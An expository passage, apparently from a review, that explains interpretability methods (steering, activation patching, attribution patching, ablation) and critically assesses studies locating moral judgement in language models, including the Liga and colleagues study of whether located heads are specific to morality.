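The invented vectors v_K = (4, 1) and v_U = (4, −1) have similar proportions. Their shared part is s = (4, 0) and their specific part is d = (0, 1). The specific part makes up 1/17 of the squared length, or about 6%, compared with 5 to 8% in the real models. In those models, the shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some ethical theory without naming one. As with the driver and the cyclist, the prompt pairs varied two things at once, both whether to apply a theory and which one.

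Subtracting one theory's vector from the other's leaves only the part that differs between them. But steering with this difference at the same strength as the original vectors was only about a tenth as selective as a plain instruction. The method can work better for other contrasts, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone pushed replies in different directions.

The rival vector rules out a general push, which controls using random vectors or unrelated text would miss. It is uncertain how far the result extends, because Xu and Sun built their vectors from instructions. Pairs that change a fact in the story, such as whether harm is intended, contain no request to apply a theory, but they may share something else, such as the presence of a victim.

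*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a compatible result for six moral systems in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction, but all the directions lay in a small shared space related to endorsement, and the researchers could often substitute one for another when they intervened. The substitutions did not work equally well both ways, so the models did not represent the systems identically.

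Because the comparison covers six systems, the overlap can't be peculiar to one pair of theories. The overlap also means that a probe may tell two systems apart even though steering with either system's direction mostly changes how strongly the model endorses an act. The researchers could recover the shared space in base models, and found that subsequent training on example replies reshaped it more than the training on preferences between replies that followed.

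## Copying activations from one prompt into the other

Steering shifts the model's activations in the same average direction on every prompt, so it can change a verdict through a mechanism the model would not normally use. Activation patching stays closer to the model's normal processing because it copies in activations that the model produced on the other prompt in the pair.

### Two prompts and three runs

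*PatchLens* (2026) describes patching as an experiment with two prompts and three runs. With the invented pair about the trapped dog, the steps are:

1. Run the model on "Breaking a window to rescue a trapped dog is morally" and save its activations. This is the *clean* run.
2. Run it on the version with "frighten". This is the *corrupt* run, although nothing is wrong with the prompt.
3. Run the "frighten" version again, but overwrite the activation at one place in the model with the one saved from the "rescue" run. This is the *patched* run.

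The place can be a whole hidden state, the output of one attention head or a single neuron. Researchers usually repeat the third step for many places and compare the results by their *recovery*:

R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

The logarithmic scores of the two prompts were 1.37 and −1.91. If copying the output of one head brings the "frighten" score up to −0.27, the recovery is R = (−0.27 + 1.91) / (1.37 + 1.91) = 1.64 / 3.28 = 0.5, so this head's activity is enough to move the score halfway to the clean score. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it reproduced the clean score.

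Patching finds only activity that differs between the two runs. A head that detects a request for a moral judgement does the same thing in both, so its recovery is 0 even if the model could not answer without it. Patching also cannot separate the intended factor from a confound, such as the pleasant tone of "rescue".

### Positions, direction and score

To copy a hidden state, researchers need to know which token in the other prompt it corresponds to. If a model splits "frighten" into two tokens but keeps "rescue" whole, every later word in the "frighten" prompt moves one place to the right. Someone who copies the eighth hidden state will paste the state for "dog" over the state for "trapped". Zhang and Wang (2026) had to leave out some comparisons in *When Attribution Patching Lies* for this kind of reason. Their task needed two-digit numbers to be single tokens, and a Gemma model splits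 them.

Liga and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both versions the same number of tokens. Another solution is to patch only the last token, which has the same role in both prompts. But a patch there misses information that is still at an earlier word, so it may have no effect in the early layers even if the verdict depends on that information.

Copying activity from the clean run into the corrupt one tests whether that activity is *sufficient* to produce the clean verdict, while copying from the corrupt run into the clean one tests whether the clean run's activity is *necessary* to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the difference with two simple circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In a moral version of their example, one head signals that someone was hurt and another signals that the agent meant it. Both heads signal in the run that ends in "wrong",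 and neither does in the other run.

| The model answers "wrong" if… | Copy one head out of the "wrong" run | Copy one head into the "wrong" run |
|---|---|---|
| both heads signal | No change | "Wrong" disappears |
| either head signals | "Wrong" appears | No change |

A researcher who tried only one direction could miss both heads. The second row is realistic, because some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

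They also recommend measuring the verdict on a logarithmic scale, because adding 2 to one answer's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But on this scale, a patch that merely damages the model can appear to work. If a patch damaged the model's reading of the "frighten" sentence, positive and negative words might become equally likely. The score would then be 0 and the recovery 1.91 / 3.28, or 0.58, which is higher than for the head above. Looking at the answer words separately helps to catch this, because damage makes "wrong" less likely without specifically making "justified" more likely.

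### When one direction does more than the whole layer

Researchers can also copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, for example a supposed direction for intent. This seems more precise than copying the whole activation, but it can give a false location. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

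y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output therefore equals x, and all the information passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ is always 0, so it never affects the output, although a nonzero value could.

For the input 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and for the input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first changes the output to 5, as it should. But copying along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), which also gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has made h₂ nonzero. A researcher would conclude that the diagonal carries the information, although the network normally doesn't use it.

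Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to identify which of two people receives a gift. They searched the neurons of one layer for the direction with the largest effect. Copying along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but copying *all* of the layer's neurons slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. The same test barely changed the effect of a direction they found in the hidden state, so copying along a direction can work. If copying a whole component does nothing, a large effect from one direction inside it is suspect.

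### Faster estimates and their errors

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one on 100 pairs takes over 100,000 runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from a single backward pass per pair, the calculation that developers also use in training:

estimated effect = g · (a_clean − a_corrupt)

Here a is a component's activation and g is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the activation in the corrupt run changes slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from one activation to the other.

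That assumption can be badly wrong. Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, so a researcher who followed up only the 20 highest estimates would have missed it. Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. A correction for this reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4% when the model chose between names, but only from 53% to 49% when it recalled facts.

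The errors follow a pattern, though. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error, and their errors recurred on other prompts for the same task. The researchers patched a few prompts exactly and used the errors they found to correct the estimates for the rest. This reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75 to 79%.

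These tasks all involved names, facts, numbers or grammar, so the errors could be larger or smaller on moral prompts. Anyone who uses the estimates on moral pairs should also patch some components exactly, including a few with low estimates.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person who caused it knew about it and did not care either way. This is the *Knobe effect*, named after Joshua Knobe, who described it in 2003. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for this effect in language models and used patching to find where it arises.

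The 80 scenarios came from research on people. Half had a harmful side effect and half had a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentionally he caused the deaths, from 0 to 10. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of participants in the original study. The gap is the mean rating for harmful side effects minus the mean for helpful ones.

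| Model | Gap, base | Gap, fine-tuned | Lowest gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For comparison, the gap was 3.15 among 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios in an earlier study. Fine-tuning also widened the gap in three other models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, so this part of the result seems solid.

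It is less clear that the base models judge the two kinds of side effect alike. Their mean ratings all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, and a model that produced random numbers from 0 to 10 would average 5 for both. Raimondi and colleagues could test whether the ratings are random by asking the base models a question with an obvious answer, such as whether Bill released the gadget on purpose.

Unlike in usual patching, Raimondi and colleagues used the same prompt for both runs but different models. They ran the base model up to a given layer, copied its hidden states into the fine-tuned model at that layer, and let the fine-tuned model finish, repeating this for every layer. In each model, patching at least one layer nearly eliminated the gap, so they concluded that the bias is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers.

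Replacing the hidden states at layer 20 with the base model's removes the effects of everything fine-tuning changed in the layers up to and including 20. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this feature of patching. If fine-tuning had created the Knobe effect entirely in layer 5, patching at either layer 5 or layer 20 would remove it. A gap near zero at layer 20 therefore shows only that the fine-tuned layers above it don't produce the effect from the base model's states.

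The patched models' scores on general tests also suggest that the intervention undid much more than one bias. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, patching reversed 79 to 96% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the scores. Patched Mistral scored 46% on TruthfulQA, down from 56% before patching and not far above the base model's 43%. Raimondi and colleagues report that general performance changed by only about 1%, but this is an average over four tests, and for Mistral the 10-point loss on TruthfulQA mostly cancels gains on two of the others.

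The near-zero gaps also call for caution. Restoring the base model's behaviour should bring back its gap, which was 0.24 for Llama and 0.51 for Gemma, but the lowest patched gaps are smaller. Each is the lowest gap from dozens of layers, so chance probably lowered it. A patched model that rated everything 5 would also have a gap of zero, and the paper reports the patched models' gaps but not their ratings.

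Swapping a single layer's weights between the two models would be a better way to locate the effect. If the effect is in that layer, the swap should remove it from the fine-tuned model and might create it in the base model.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the hidden states, and the model *uses* it if changing it changes the answer. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether instruction tuning teaches a model to represent how a story is framed, or to use a representation it already has.

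The study used 100 dilemmas based on two fictional series, *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each written in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. It tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on these by asking whether the actions were justified. The score is the logit (the value before the model computes probabilities) for "Yes" minus the logit for "No".

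| Sympathetic against condemning version | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best probe | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Mean shift in the score | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Cosine between the difference vector and the yes/no direction, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The mean shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by almost 200,000. A few very large shifts raise the mean, but even the median shift of 6.83 multiplies the odds by about 900. In the base model, a probe could tell the versions apart almost as well, but the answer hardly changed. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the base model represents the framing without using it, and that instruction tuning connects the representation to the verdict.

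The results show that high probe accuracy is poor evidence that a verdict depends on what the probe detects. It is harder to tell whether the base model ignores the framing when it judges, because it may only be continuing the text without judging at all. Giving the model a few worked examples before each dilemma, as Liga and colleagues did, would make the test fairer.

Patching could hardly have shown whether framing has a causal effect in the base model. Recovery becomes unstable when the two scores are close, so Konrad and colleagues calculated it only for dilemmas with a gap of at least 2. The interval in the table implies that the base model's shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so hardly any dilemmas would have qualified. The claim that framing has no causal effect in the base model is therefore based on the absence of a shift in its scores.

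### Patching and ablating the tuned model

Konrad and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state at layer 20 of 34 in the tuned model. On the 83 dilemmas with a large enough gap, copying from the condemning run into the sympathetic one recovered 0.89 of the difference, and copying the other way recovered 0.52. They attribute the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn.

Part of this can be checked from the average scores, which were about −12 for the condemning versions, −8 for the abstract ones and 0.1 for the sympathetic ones. If a patch only erased the framing and left the model with its score for the abstract version, recovery would be (−8 − 0.1) / (−12 − 0.1) = 0.67 in one direction and 0.33 in the other, an asymmetry of about the observed size. But both measured values are higher than this, so the copied activations probably also carried some of the framing of the prompt they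 came from.

As with the Knobe effect, the layer number shows when the information has arrived, not where the model worked it out. Copying only the output of layer 20's attention heads recovered 0.14 in each direction.

*Shingeki no Features*, an earlier version of the study with 40 dilemmas, used steering instead. Adding the average difference in activations between the two framings recovered less than 5% of the gap. The average direction is evidently a small part of what a whole hidden state carries. The rest could be specific to each dilemma, such as who did what to whom.

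Konrad and colleagues then used *head ablation* to find the components involved. They ranked the heads by how much their output at the last token differed between the two framings along the yes/no direction. They then replaced the output of each of the top ten with its average over the dataset, which removes information about the particular story but keeps the activity at a normal level.

| Heads ablated | Shift between framings |
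|---|---|
| None | 12.18 |
| Ten that push the score towards the framing's side | 5.04 |
| Ten that push against it | 14.65 |
| Ten chosen at random (mean of ten draws) | 12.41 |

The top ten heads therefore account for 59% of the shift, and the random draws show that the failure of ten heads does not by itself explain this result. The share could be lower on new dilemmas because the researchers chose and tested the heads on the same 100.

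The ranking also favours heads that write directly towards "Yes" or "No". The strongest are in layers 23 and 24, after most of the relevant information has reached the last token. A head that detects from the middle of the story whether anyone had a choice would rank low, even if the verdict depended entirely on it. The ten heads are therefore better described as outputting the verdict than as assessing the framing.

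### What changes with the framing

Konrad and colleagues describe the versions of a dilemma as framings of the same event. The examples in their appendix differ in much more than tone. One is about a man who sets off a weapon that kills most of humanity:

- **Sympathetic.** The man tells the story. The other nations have agreed to exterminate his people, and he looked for another way and found none.
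- **Condemning.** A refugee boy who dies in the attack tells the story. He knows nothing about the planned extermination.
- **Abstract.** A neutral summary mentions the extermination, but adds that a smaller demonstration of the weapon would have been enough.

Someone who reads only the boy's account has no reason to think that the attack was self-defence. If that reader condemns the attack and a reader of the man's account hesitates, their judgements differ because they have different facts, not because either was misled by the framing.

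In the other example, even the people being judged differ between the two versions. The sympathetic version praises a servant who holds a door shut against attackers until it destroys him. The condemning version is about the family he served, who used him without his understanding it and left him to die. A model can approve of the servant and disapprove of the family, so it can answer "Yes" to one version and "No" to the other without being inconsistent.

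If these examples are typical, the texts in each pair differ in something like whether they make the conduct look good or bad, by whatever means. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the base and tuned models, because both are given the same texts. But the tuned model may mostly be using differences in what happened, which a judge should take into account.

The exceptions support the same conclusion. In 17 dilemmas, the sympathetic version made the tuned model *less* approving, and in 15 of those the sympathetic account comes from a wrongdoer or someone on their side. The published averages imply a mean shift of about −5 for these 15, compared with 15.2 for the other 85. Konrad and colleagues take this to mean that the model responds to the act and not to the narrator's attitude. This is plausible, but the study attributes the shift to framing, which fits poorly with this interpretation.

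They ran three controls:

- **Style.** In ten dilemmas they kept length, register and emotional vocabulary the same in both versions. The shift was still 10.8, and it was positive in all ten. Style is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though equal vocabulary does not guarantee equal facts.
- **Names.** In 40 dilemmas they replaced the names with labels such as "Servant H". The shift fell from 9.0 to 6.2. Familiarity with the characters may explain up to a third of the effect in these stories, or more if the model still recognises the plots, which stayed the same.
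- **Sentiment.** They wrote 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the difference between these pairs had a cosine of only 0.02 with the yes/no direction, compared with 0.31 for the dilemmas. It stayed near zero when they added the question about justified actions.

The sentiment control rules out a response to pleasant wording in general. But its prompts describe the weather, and nobody in them acts, so asking whether an action was justified makes no sense. A closer control would keep the narrator, the facts and the person being judged the same, and describe the same conduct warmly in one version and coldly in the other.

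The shift appeared in nine other instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It ranged from 3.6 in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.8 in the largest Qwen model. Llama's difference vector pointed towards "Yes" almost as much as Gemma's did (cosine 0.25), so the angle is a poor predictor of the size of the effect. The paper's main claim depends on the comparison between base and tuned models, which covers only Gemma-3-4B. Repeating that comparison on other models should be feasible, since Yu and colleagues worked with base versions of Llama and Qwen models.

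### Blocking one path between components

Replacing a hidden state affects everything that later layers compute from it. Interrupting the signal from one set of components to another is more selective. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) did this to make models favour either utilitarian or deontological reasoning.

The researchers used probes to find attention heads that carry information relevant to both utilitarianism and deontology. They also picked out neurons whose weights align with the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology". To favour one theory, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the neurons belonging only to the other theory, though those neurons could still receive signals from elsewhere. They then gave the models 495 summarised posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and measured the probability that an answer starting "From a" would continue with "utilitarianism"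 instead of "deontology".

| Model | No intervention | Towards utilitarianism | Towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |

In Llama and Yi, both interventions moved the answers in the intended direction. In Vicuna, the intervention meant to favour utilitarianism made utilitarian answers 20 points less likely. Yuan and colleagues call this a milder response, but the change was in the wrong direction. This suggests that, at least in this model, the neurons do not correspond to the two theories in the way their labels imply.

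The measure is also very similar to the method used to select neurons. Blocking neurons because they align with the word "deontology" might make the model less likely to use that word without changing how it reasons. Human raters provided some evidence against this, finding that the justification matched the named theory in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. However, a model that has already written "From a utilitarianism perspective" will probably continue with a justification that fits.

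The intervention is also less local than it sounds, because each theory's own neurons make up 15 to 26% of a layer on average. Any layer with shared heads counted as a place where the paths split, unless its two sets of neurons were identical. Blocking the same heads from an equal number of other neurons would show how much the choice of neurons matters.

The experiment tests a connection between components, which neither whole-state patching nor head ablation can do. It does not show that the connection affects moral verdicts, because a model can name a different theory and still reach the same verdict. Researchers could test this by scoring the model's verdict on whether the narrator was at fault, with and without the block.

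## Testing located components against non-moral norms

Researchers have called a head, neuron or feature moral because it behaves differently on moral and neutral prompts, or because changing it changes a moral verdict. Neither result shows that the component is specific to morality. A model might use the same components to judge that mocking a crying child is cruel, that ignoring your host is rude, and that setting off without checking the tent is foolish.

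Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs with pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Of the earlier component studies they review, only the one by Yu and colleagues had compared moral content with another kind of norm.

### Three readings of a "moral" component

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the cue word "morally". A head that changes the answer could be responding to any of these features, and each possibility predicts a different pattern across prompts.

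| If the head responds to… | With "morally" in the prompt | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| moral content | It matters most for moral pairs | It still matters most for moral pairs |
| any judgement by a norm | It matters equally for moral pairs and pairs about other norms, and less for pairs that judge nobody | The same |
| the word "morally" | It matters equally for all pairs | It stops mattering |

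Comparing moral and neutral prompts can't show whether a component responds to moral content or to norms in general, because either kind of component would respond more strongly to the moral prompts. If the neutral prompts also lack the word "morally", the component may just be responding to that word.

### The 227 pairs

Liga and colleagues used the language model Claude to draft pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. Five annotators then rated 242 of these pairs without knowing which category each was meant for. They chose the better version, said whether the phrases were judgements of anyone's conduct or work, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference involved each of five standards. A pair was kept only if at least four annotators agreed with the intended better version and the intended kind of standard. Non-moral pairs also had to stay within a limit on how moral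 they seemed.

| Standard | Pairs kept | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking a mansion's hedges |
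| Evidence | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |

The phrases in the table are slightly shortened. Annotators gave the moral pairs a mean moral rating of 2.8 and the 107 pairs about other norms a mean of 0.2. For 61 of those 107 pairs, every annotator gave a zero.

Each pair appeared after the two example sentences about a sunny day and a flat tire, once ending in "is morally" and once ending in only "is". The 14 models were seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and their instruction-tuned versions.

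Before running any model on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result. They would divide how much a set of heads mattered for moral pairs by how much it mattered for pairs about other norms. If the whole confidence interval for this ratio lay between 0.8 and 1.25, they would conclude that the heads were not meaningfully specific to morality. If it lay entirely above 1.5, they would conclude that the heads mattered much more for moral pairs. Setting these rules in advance made it harder to choose a flattering interpretation afterwards, but the rules covered only the main tests. Many of the follow-up experiments below are exploratory.

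### Shares of the effect

The tested heads came from an earlier search on 73 other moral pairs, built like those in Liga and Yu's 2025 study. The researchers patched each head's output from the better version into the worse one and measured how much the score changed. They did the same on 32 control pairs about things like the weather. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the controls.

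If 86% of a model's heads seem to specialise in morality, a more likely explanation is that all effects tend to be larger on one set of pairs than on the other, for reasons unrelated to any particular head. An invented model with three heads shows how this overall difference can mislead.

| Head | Effect, moral pair | Effect, control pair | Share, moral pair | Share, control pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
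| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 24% | 36% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.06 | 16% | 24% |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

The total effect is twice as large on the moral pair as on the non-moral pair. Relative to that total, only head A has a larger effect on the moral pair, by a factor of 1.5. If we compared raw effects instead, we would class all three heads as moral, because each has a larger raw effect on the moral pair, and the factor for head A would be 3.

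Liga and colleagues therefore divide the size of each head's effect *e* on a pair by the sum over all heads:

share of head h on pair i = |e_ih| / Σ_k |e_ik|

In Llama-3.2-1B, the raw effect of the head that stood out most was 4.6 times as large on moral pairs as on control pairs, but its share of the total effect was only 2.4 times as large. Shares can also mislead because they must add up to one, so heads B and C seem to matter less on the moral pair even though their raw effects grew.

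### Controls with the same ending

The original control pairs ended in phrases like "is typically", and each had its own answer words, such as "warm" and "cool". They therefore differed from the moral pairs in ending, answer words and subject all at once.

In a pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues replaced the original controls with 81 pairs about non-moral norms, which ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words as the moral pairs. Averaged over all heads, the raw effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on the original controls, but only 1.03 times the effect on the new ones. The larger average effect on moral pairs was therefore not due to moral content, though the pilot can't show whether it came from the ending, the answer words or the fact that the original controls described things.

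For sparse autoencoder features, they could test the prompts' endings separately. They took 91 features that separated moral from neutral prompts in the same model, and swapped the last words of the prompts.

| Subject of the phrase | Last word | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Neutral | the original neutral ending | 0.001 |

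The features respond far more to the last word than to the subject. A researcher who saw only the first and last rows would have reported 91 moral features.

### Choosing heads and testing them on different pairs

A model with hundreds of attention heads will always have ten that show the largest difference between two sets of prompts. Part of that difference is due to chance, so testing those heads on the same prompts will overstate it.

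Neuroscientists call this problem *circular analysis* or *double dipping*. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) with scans of people judging either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to pick the points in a brain region that differed between conditions, before splitting the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis of random numbers gave equivalent results.

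When Kriegeskorte and colleagues picked the points using independent data, accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still better than chance, and accuracy for the task fell to chance. The first finding had been exaggerated and the second was spurious, but no one could have distinguished them using the original analysis. The team also found at least one analysis of this type in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because the distortion may often be small or affect only a side result.

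Liga and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the heads from the original search on the 227 new pairs. For each model, they used the ten heads that differed most between moral and control pairs, and call these the *located heads*.

Testing on new pairs removes the bias due to luck but leaves another. The heads' shares of the effect differ a little between any two sets of phrases. In the pilot, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. Heads chosen for their large share on moral pairs will therefore tend to have a larger share on new moral pairs too, just as heads chosen on gardening pairs would on new gardening pairs.

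To measure this bias, Liga and colleagues also ran the selection in reverse. They chose ten heads using half of the pairs about non-moral norms, then measured how much those heads favoured non-moral norms on the remaining half. A preference for moral pairs would suggest something special about morality only if it exceeded this reverse preference.

### Heads that serve every kind of judgement

On the new pairs with the cue word, the located heads carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for other norms. The ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share, pooled over the 14 models, was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the cue word, the share was slightly smaller for moral pairs, with a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

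The located heads did not favour moral pairs even when the prompt ended in "is", without the cue "morally". The ratio without the cue matters because asking whether forgetting a tent is *morally* good or bad turns a practical matter into a moral question, so the model could well use any components it has for moral judgement on the non-moral pairs too.

The next table gives the share as a multiple of what ten random heads carry. It also gives the percentage by which ablating the heads reduces the model's preference for the better version.

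| | Moral pairs | Other norms | Luck and misfortune | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, with "morally" | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Share, without "morally" | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Preference lost, with "morally" | 23% | 28% | not tested | 25% |
| Preference lost, without "morally" | 18% | 21% | not tested | 14% |

The "things" column holds the 40 descriptive pairs, such as those about harvests. The lower share for these pairs could mean that the heads respond to norms, but it could also arise because the phrases contain no person. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs like "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair", in which something happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue. Without the cue word, the heads carried the same share for these as for the norms. The heads seem to contribute to evaluation in general, and to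 matter somewhat less when the phrase is about a thing.

Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads still carry more than four times the share that random heads do, so none of these results fit a response to that word. The heads also matter when the prompt is only the phrase and "is", without the example sentences. Ablating them then removed 24% of the preference on moral pairs and 22% on other norms.

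Results varied between models. In 10 of the 14, with or without the cue, ablating the located heads removed more of the preference on moral pairs than ablating any of 20 random sets of ten heads. In two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, ablating some random sets removed the preference entirely, so the comparison is not very informative for them. The share ratio is also uncertain for individual models. With the cue, its 95% interval lay inside the margin of 0.8 to 1.25 in only eight of the 14 models, though it did not lie entirely above the margin in any of them.

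The best evidence that the heads are somewhat specific to morality comes from prompts that included "is morally" but not the two example sentences. The pooled ratio for these prompts was 1.12 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.18). Heads chosen on half of the moral pairs favoured the other half by a factor of 1.18, while heads chosen on other norms did not favour those norms (0.93). The effect was small, and about two thirds of it remained when "socially" replaced "morally". When prompts included the example sentences but not "is morally", the asymmetry reversed, with ratios of 0.99 for heads chosen on moral pairs and 1.12 for heads chosen on other norms.

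The located heads work in much the same way on moral pairs and other norms. At the last token, 28% of their attention goes to "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head, and they also attend more than average to the words that differ between the versions. They contribute only about 2% of the final score directly, so they must act mainly through later components. Half of the difference between the versions has reached the last token by about two thirds of the way through the model when the cue is present, and by about halfway when it is absent. These depths are nearly the same for moral and non-moral pairs.

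The effect is also distributed similarly across the heads of base and instruction-tuned models, with a correlation of 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven model pairs. The mechanism for reaching a verdict on short phrases seems to exist before instruction tuning, although *Decoded but Unused* attributes the connection between moral framing and the verdict to that training.

To check that the result did not depend on their own phrases, Liga and colleagues used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgements. Half describe acceptable conduct and half unacceptable. Ablating the located heads removed 37 to 39% of the average score difference between the two halves, depending on the prompt. Ablating random heads removed 1 to 3%.

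The models' ability to tell acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones fell much less. With one prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario would outscore a random unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%. The heads therefore have a large effect on how strongly a model approves or disapproves and a smaller effect on which acts it approves of. All the scenarios involve moral judgements, so the results don't show whether the heads are specific to morality.

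### Features that follow the last word

Liga and colleagues also tested the sparse autoencoder features that had separated moral from neutral prompts in the original search. They used 14 *dictionaries* (trained autoencoders with their lists of features) covering seven of the models.

With "morally" at the end of the prompt, the features were 70–99% as active on the descriptive pairs as on the moral ones. They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as much as to a phrase about cruelty. Without the word, their activity on moral pairs fell to 1–33% of its former level. Other wordings gave levels in between. The percentages are medians for the ten dictionaries from deeper layers.

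| End of the prompt | Activity on moral pairs, relative to "is morally" |
|---|---|
| "is ethically" | 79% |
| "is socially" | 50% |
| "is logically" | 31% |
| "is", with "Morally speaking" at the start | 18% |
| "is" | 16% |

A dictionary can also miss most of what matters in a matched pair. To measure this, let d be the difference between the hidden states on the two versions and d′ the difference between the dictionary's two reconstructions. Then

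R² = 1 − |d − d′|² / |d|²

A dictionary scores 1 if it captures the difference between the two versions perfectly and 0 if it reconstructs both identically. With the cue, 13 of the 14 dictionaries scored below 0, and without it they scored between 0.10 and 0.49. They reconstruct each hidden state fairly well, but the difference between two nearly identical prompts is a small part of the hidden state, and the reconstruction error obscures it. If a search of these dictionaries finds no moral feature, the model may still have one.

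A new search on the 227 pairs found some features that distinguish moral pairs from other norms. Because any two groups of phrases will differ in some features, Liga and colleagues also counted the features that separate two kinds of norm from the other two. With "morally" in the prompt, comparing moral pairs with other norms produced more features than any of these splits in 12 of the 14 dictionaries, although two of those 12 yielded almost no features. Without "morally", the moral comparison produced the most features in only three dictionaries.

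The word "morally" may bring out a distinction in the model, or it may fit the moral phrases better than the others. The second explanation has some support. The etiquette pairs were distinct in five dictionaries when the prompt ended in "socially", but in none when it ended in "morally" or had no cue.

### The small part that is specific to morality

Models' completions of "is a matter of" show that they distinguish the standards that different phrases involve. A classifier trained on the located heads' output identified the right standard out of five in 83% of cases without the cue, but it did equally well on the output of ten random heads. This information is therefore widely available in the model. The located heads carry about the same share of the effect whichever standard applies.

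Some of it does affect the verdict. Liga and colleagues looked for parts of the model whose removal weakens moral verdicts more than other verdicts, and found three candidates, all in prompts without the cue.

| Removed part | Where the effect was specific to moral pairs | Loss of preference, moral pairs | Loss, other norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction associated with moral words | 7 of 8 models with up to 3 billion parameters | 2 to 11% | About half as much, or none |
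| Features that separate moral pairs from other norms | 4 of 10 dictionaries | 5 to 10% | Smaller, often close to none |
| The 25 neurons per layer that best separate moral pairs from other norms | 4 of 14 models, all Llama | 5 to 9% | At most 2% |

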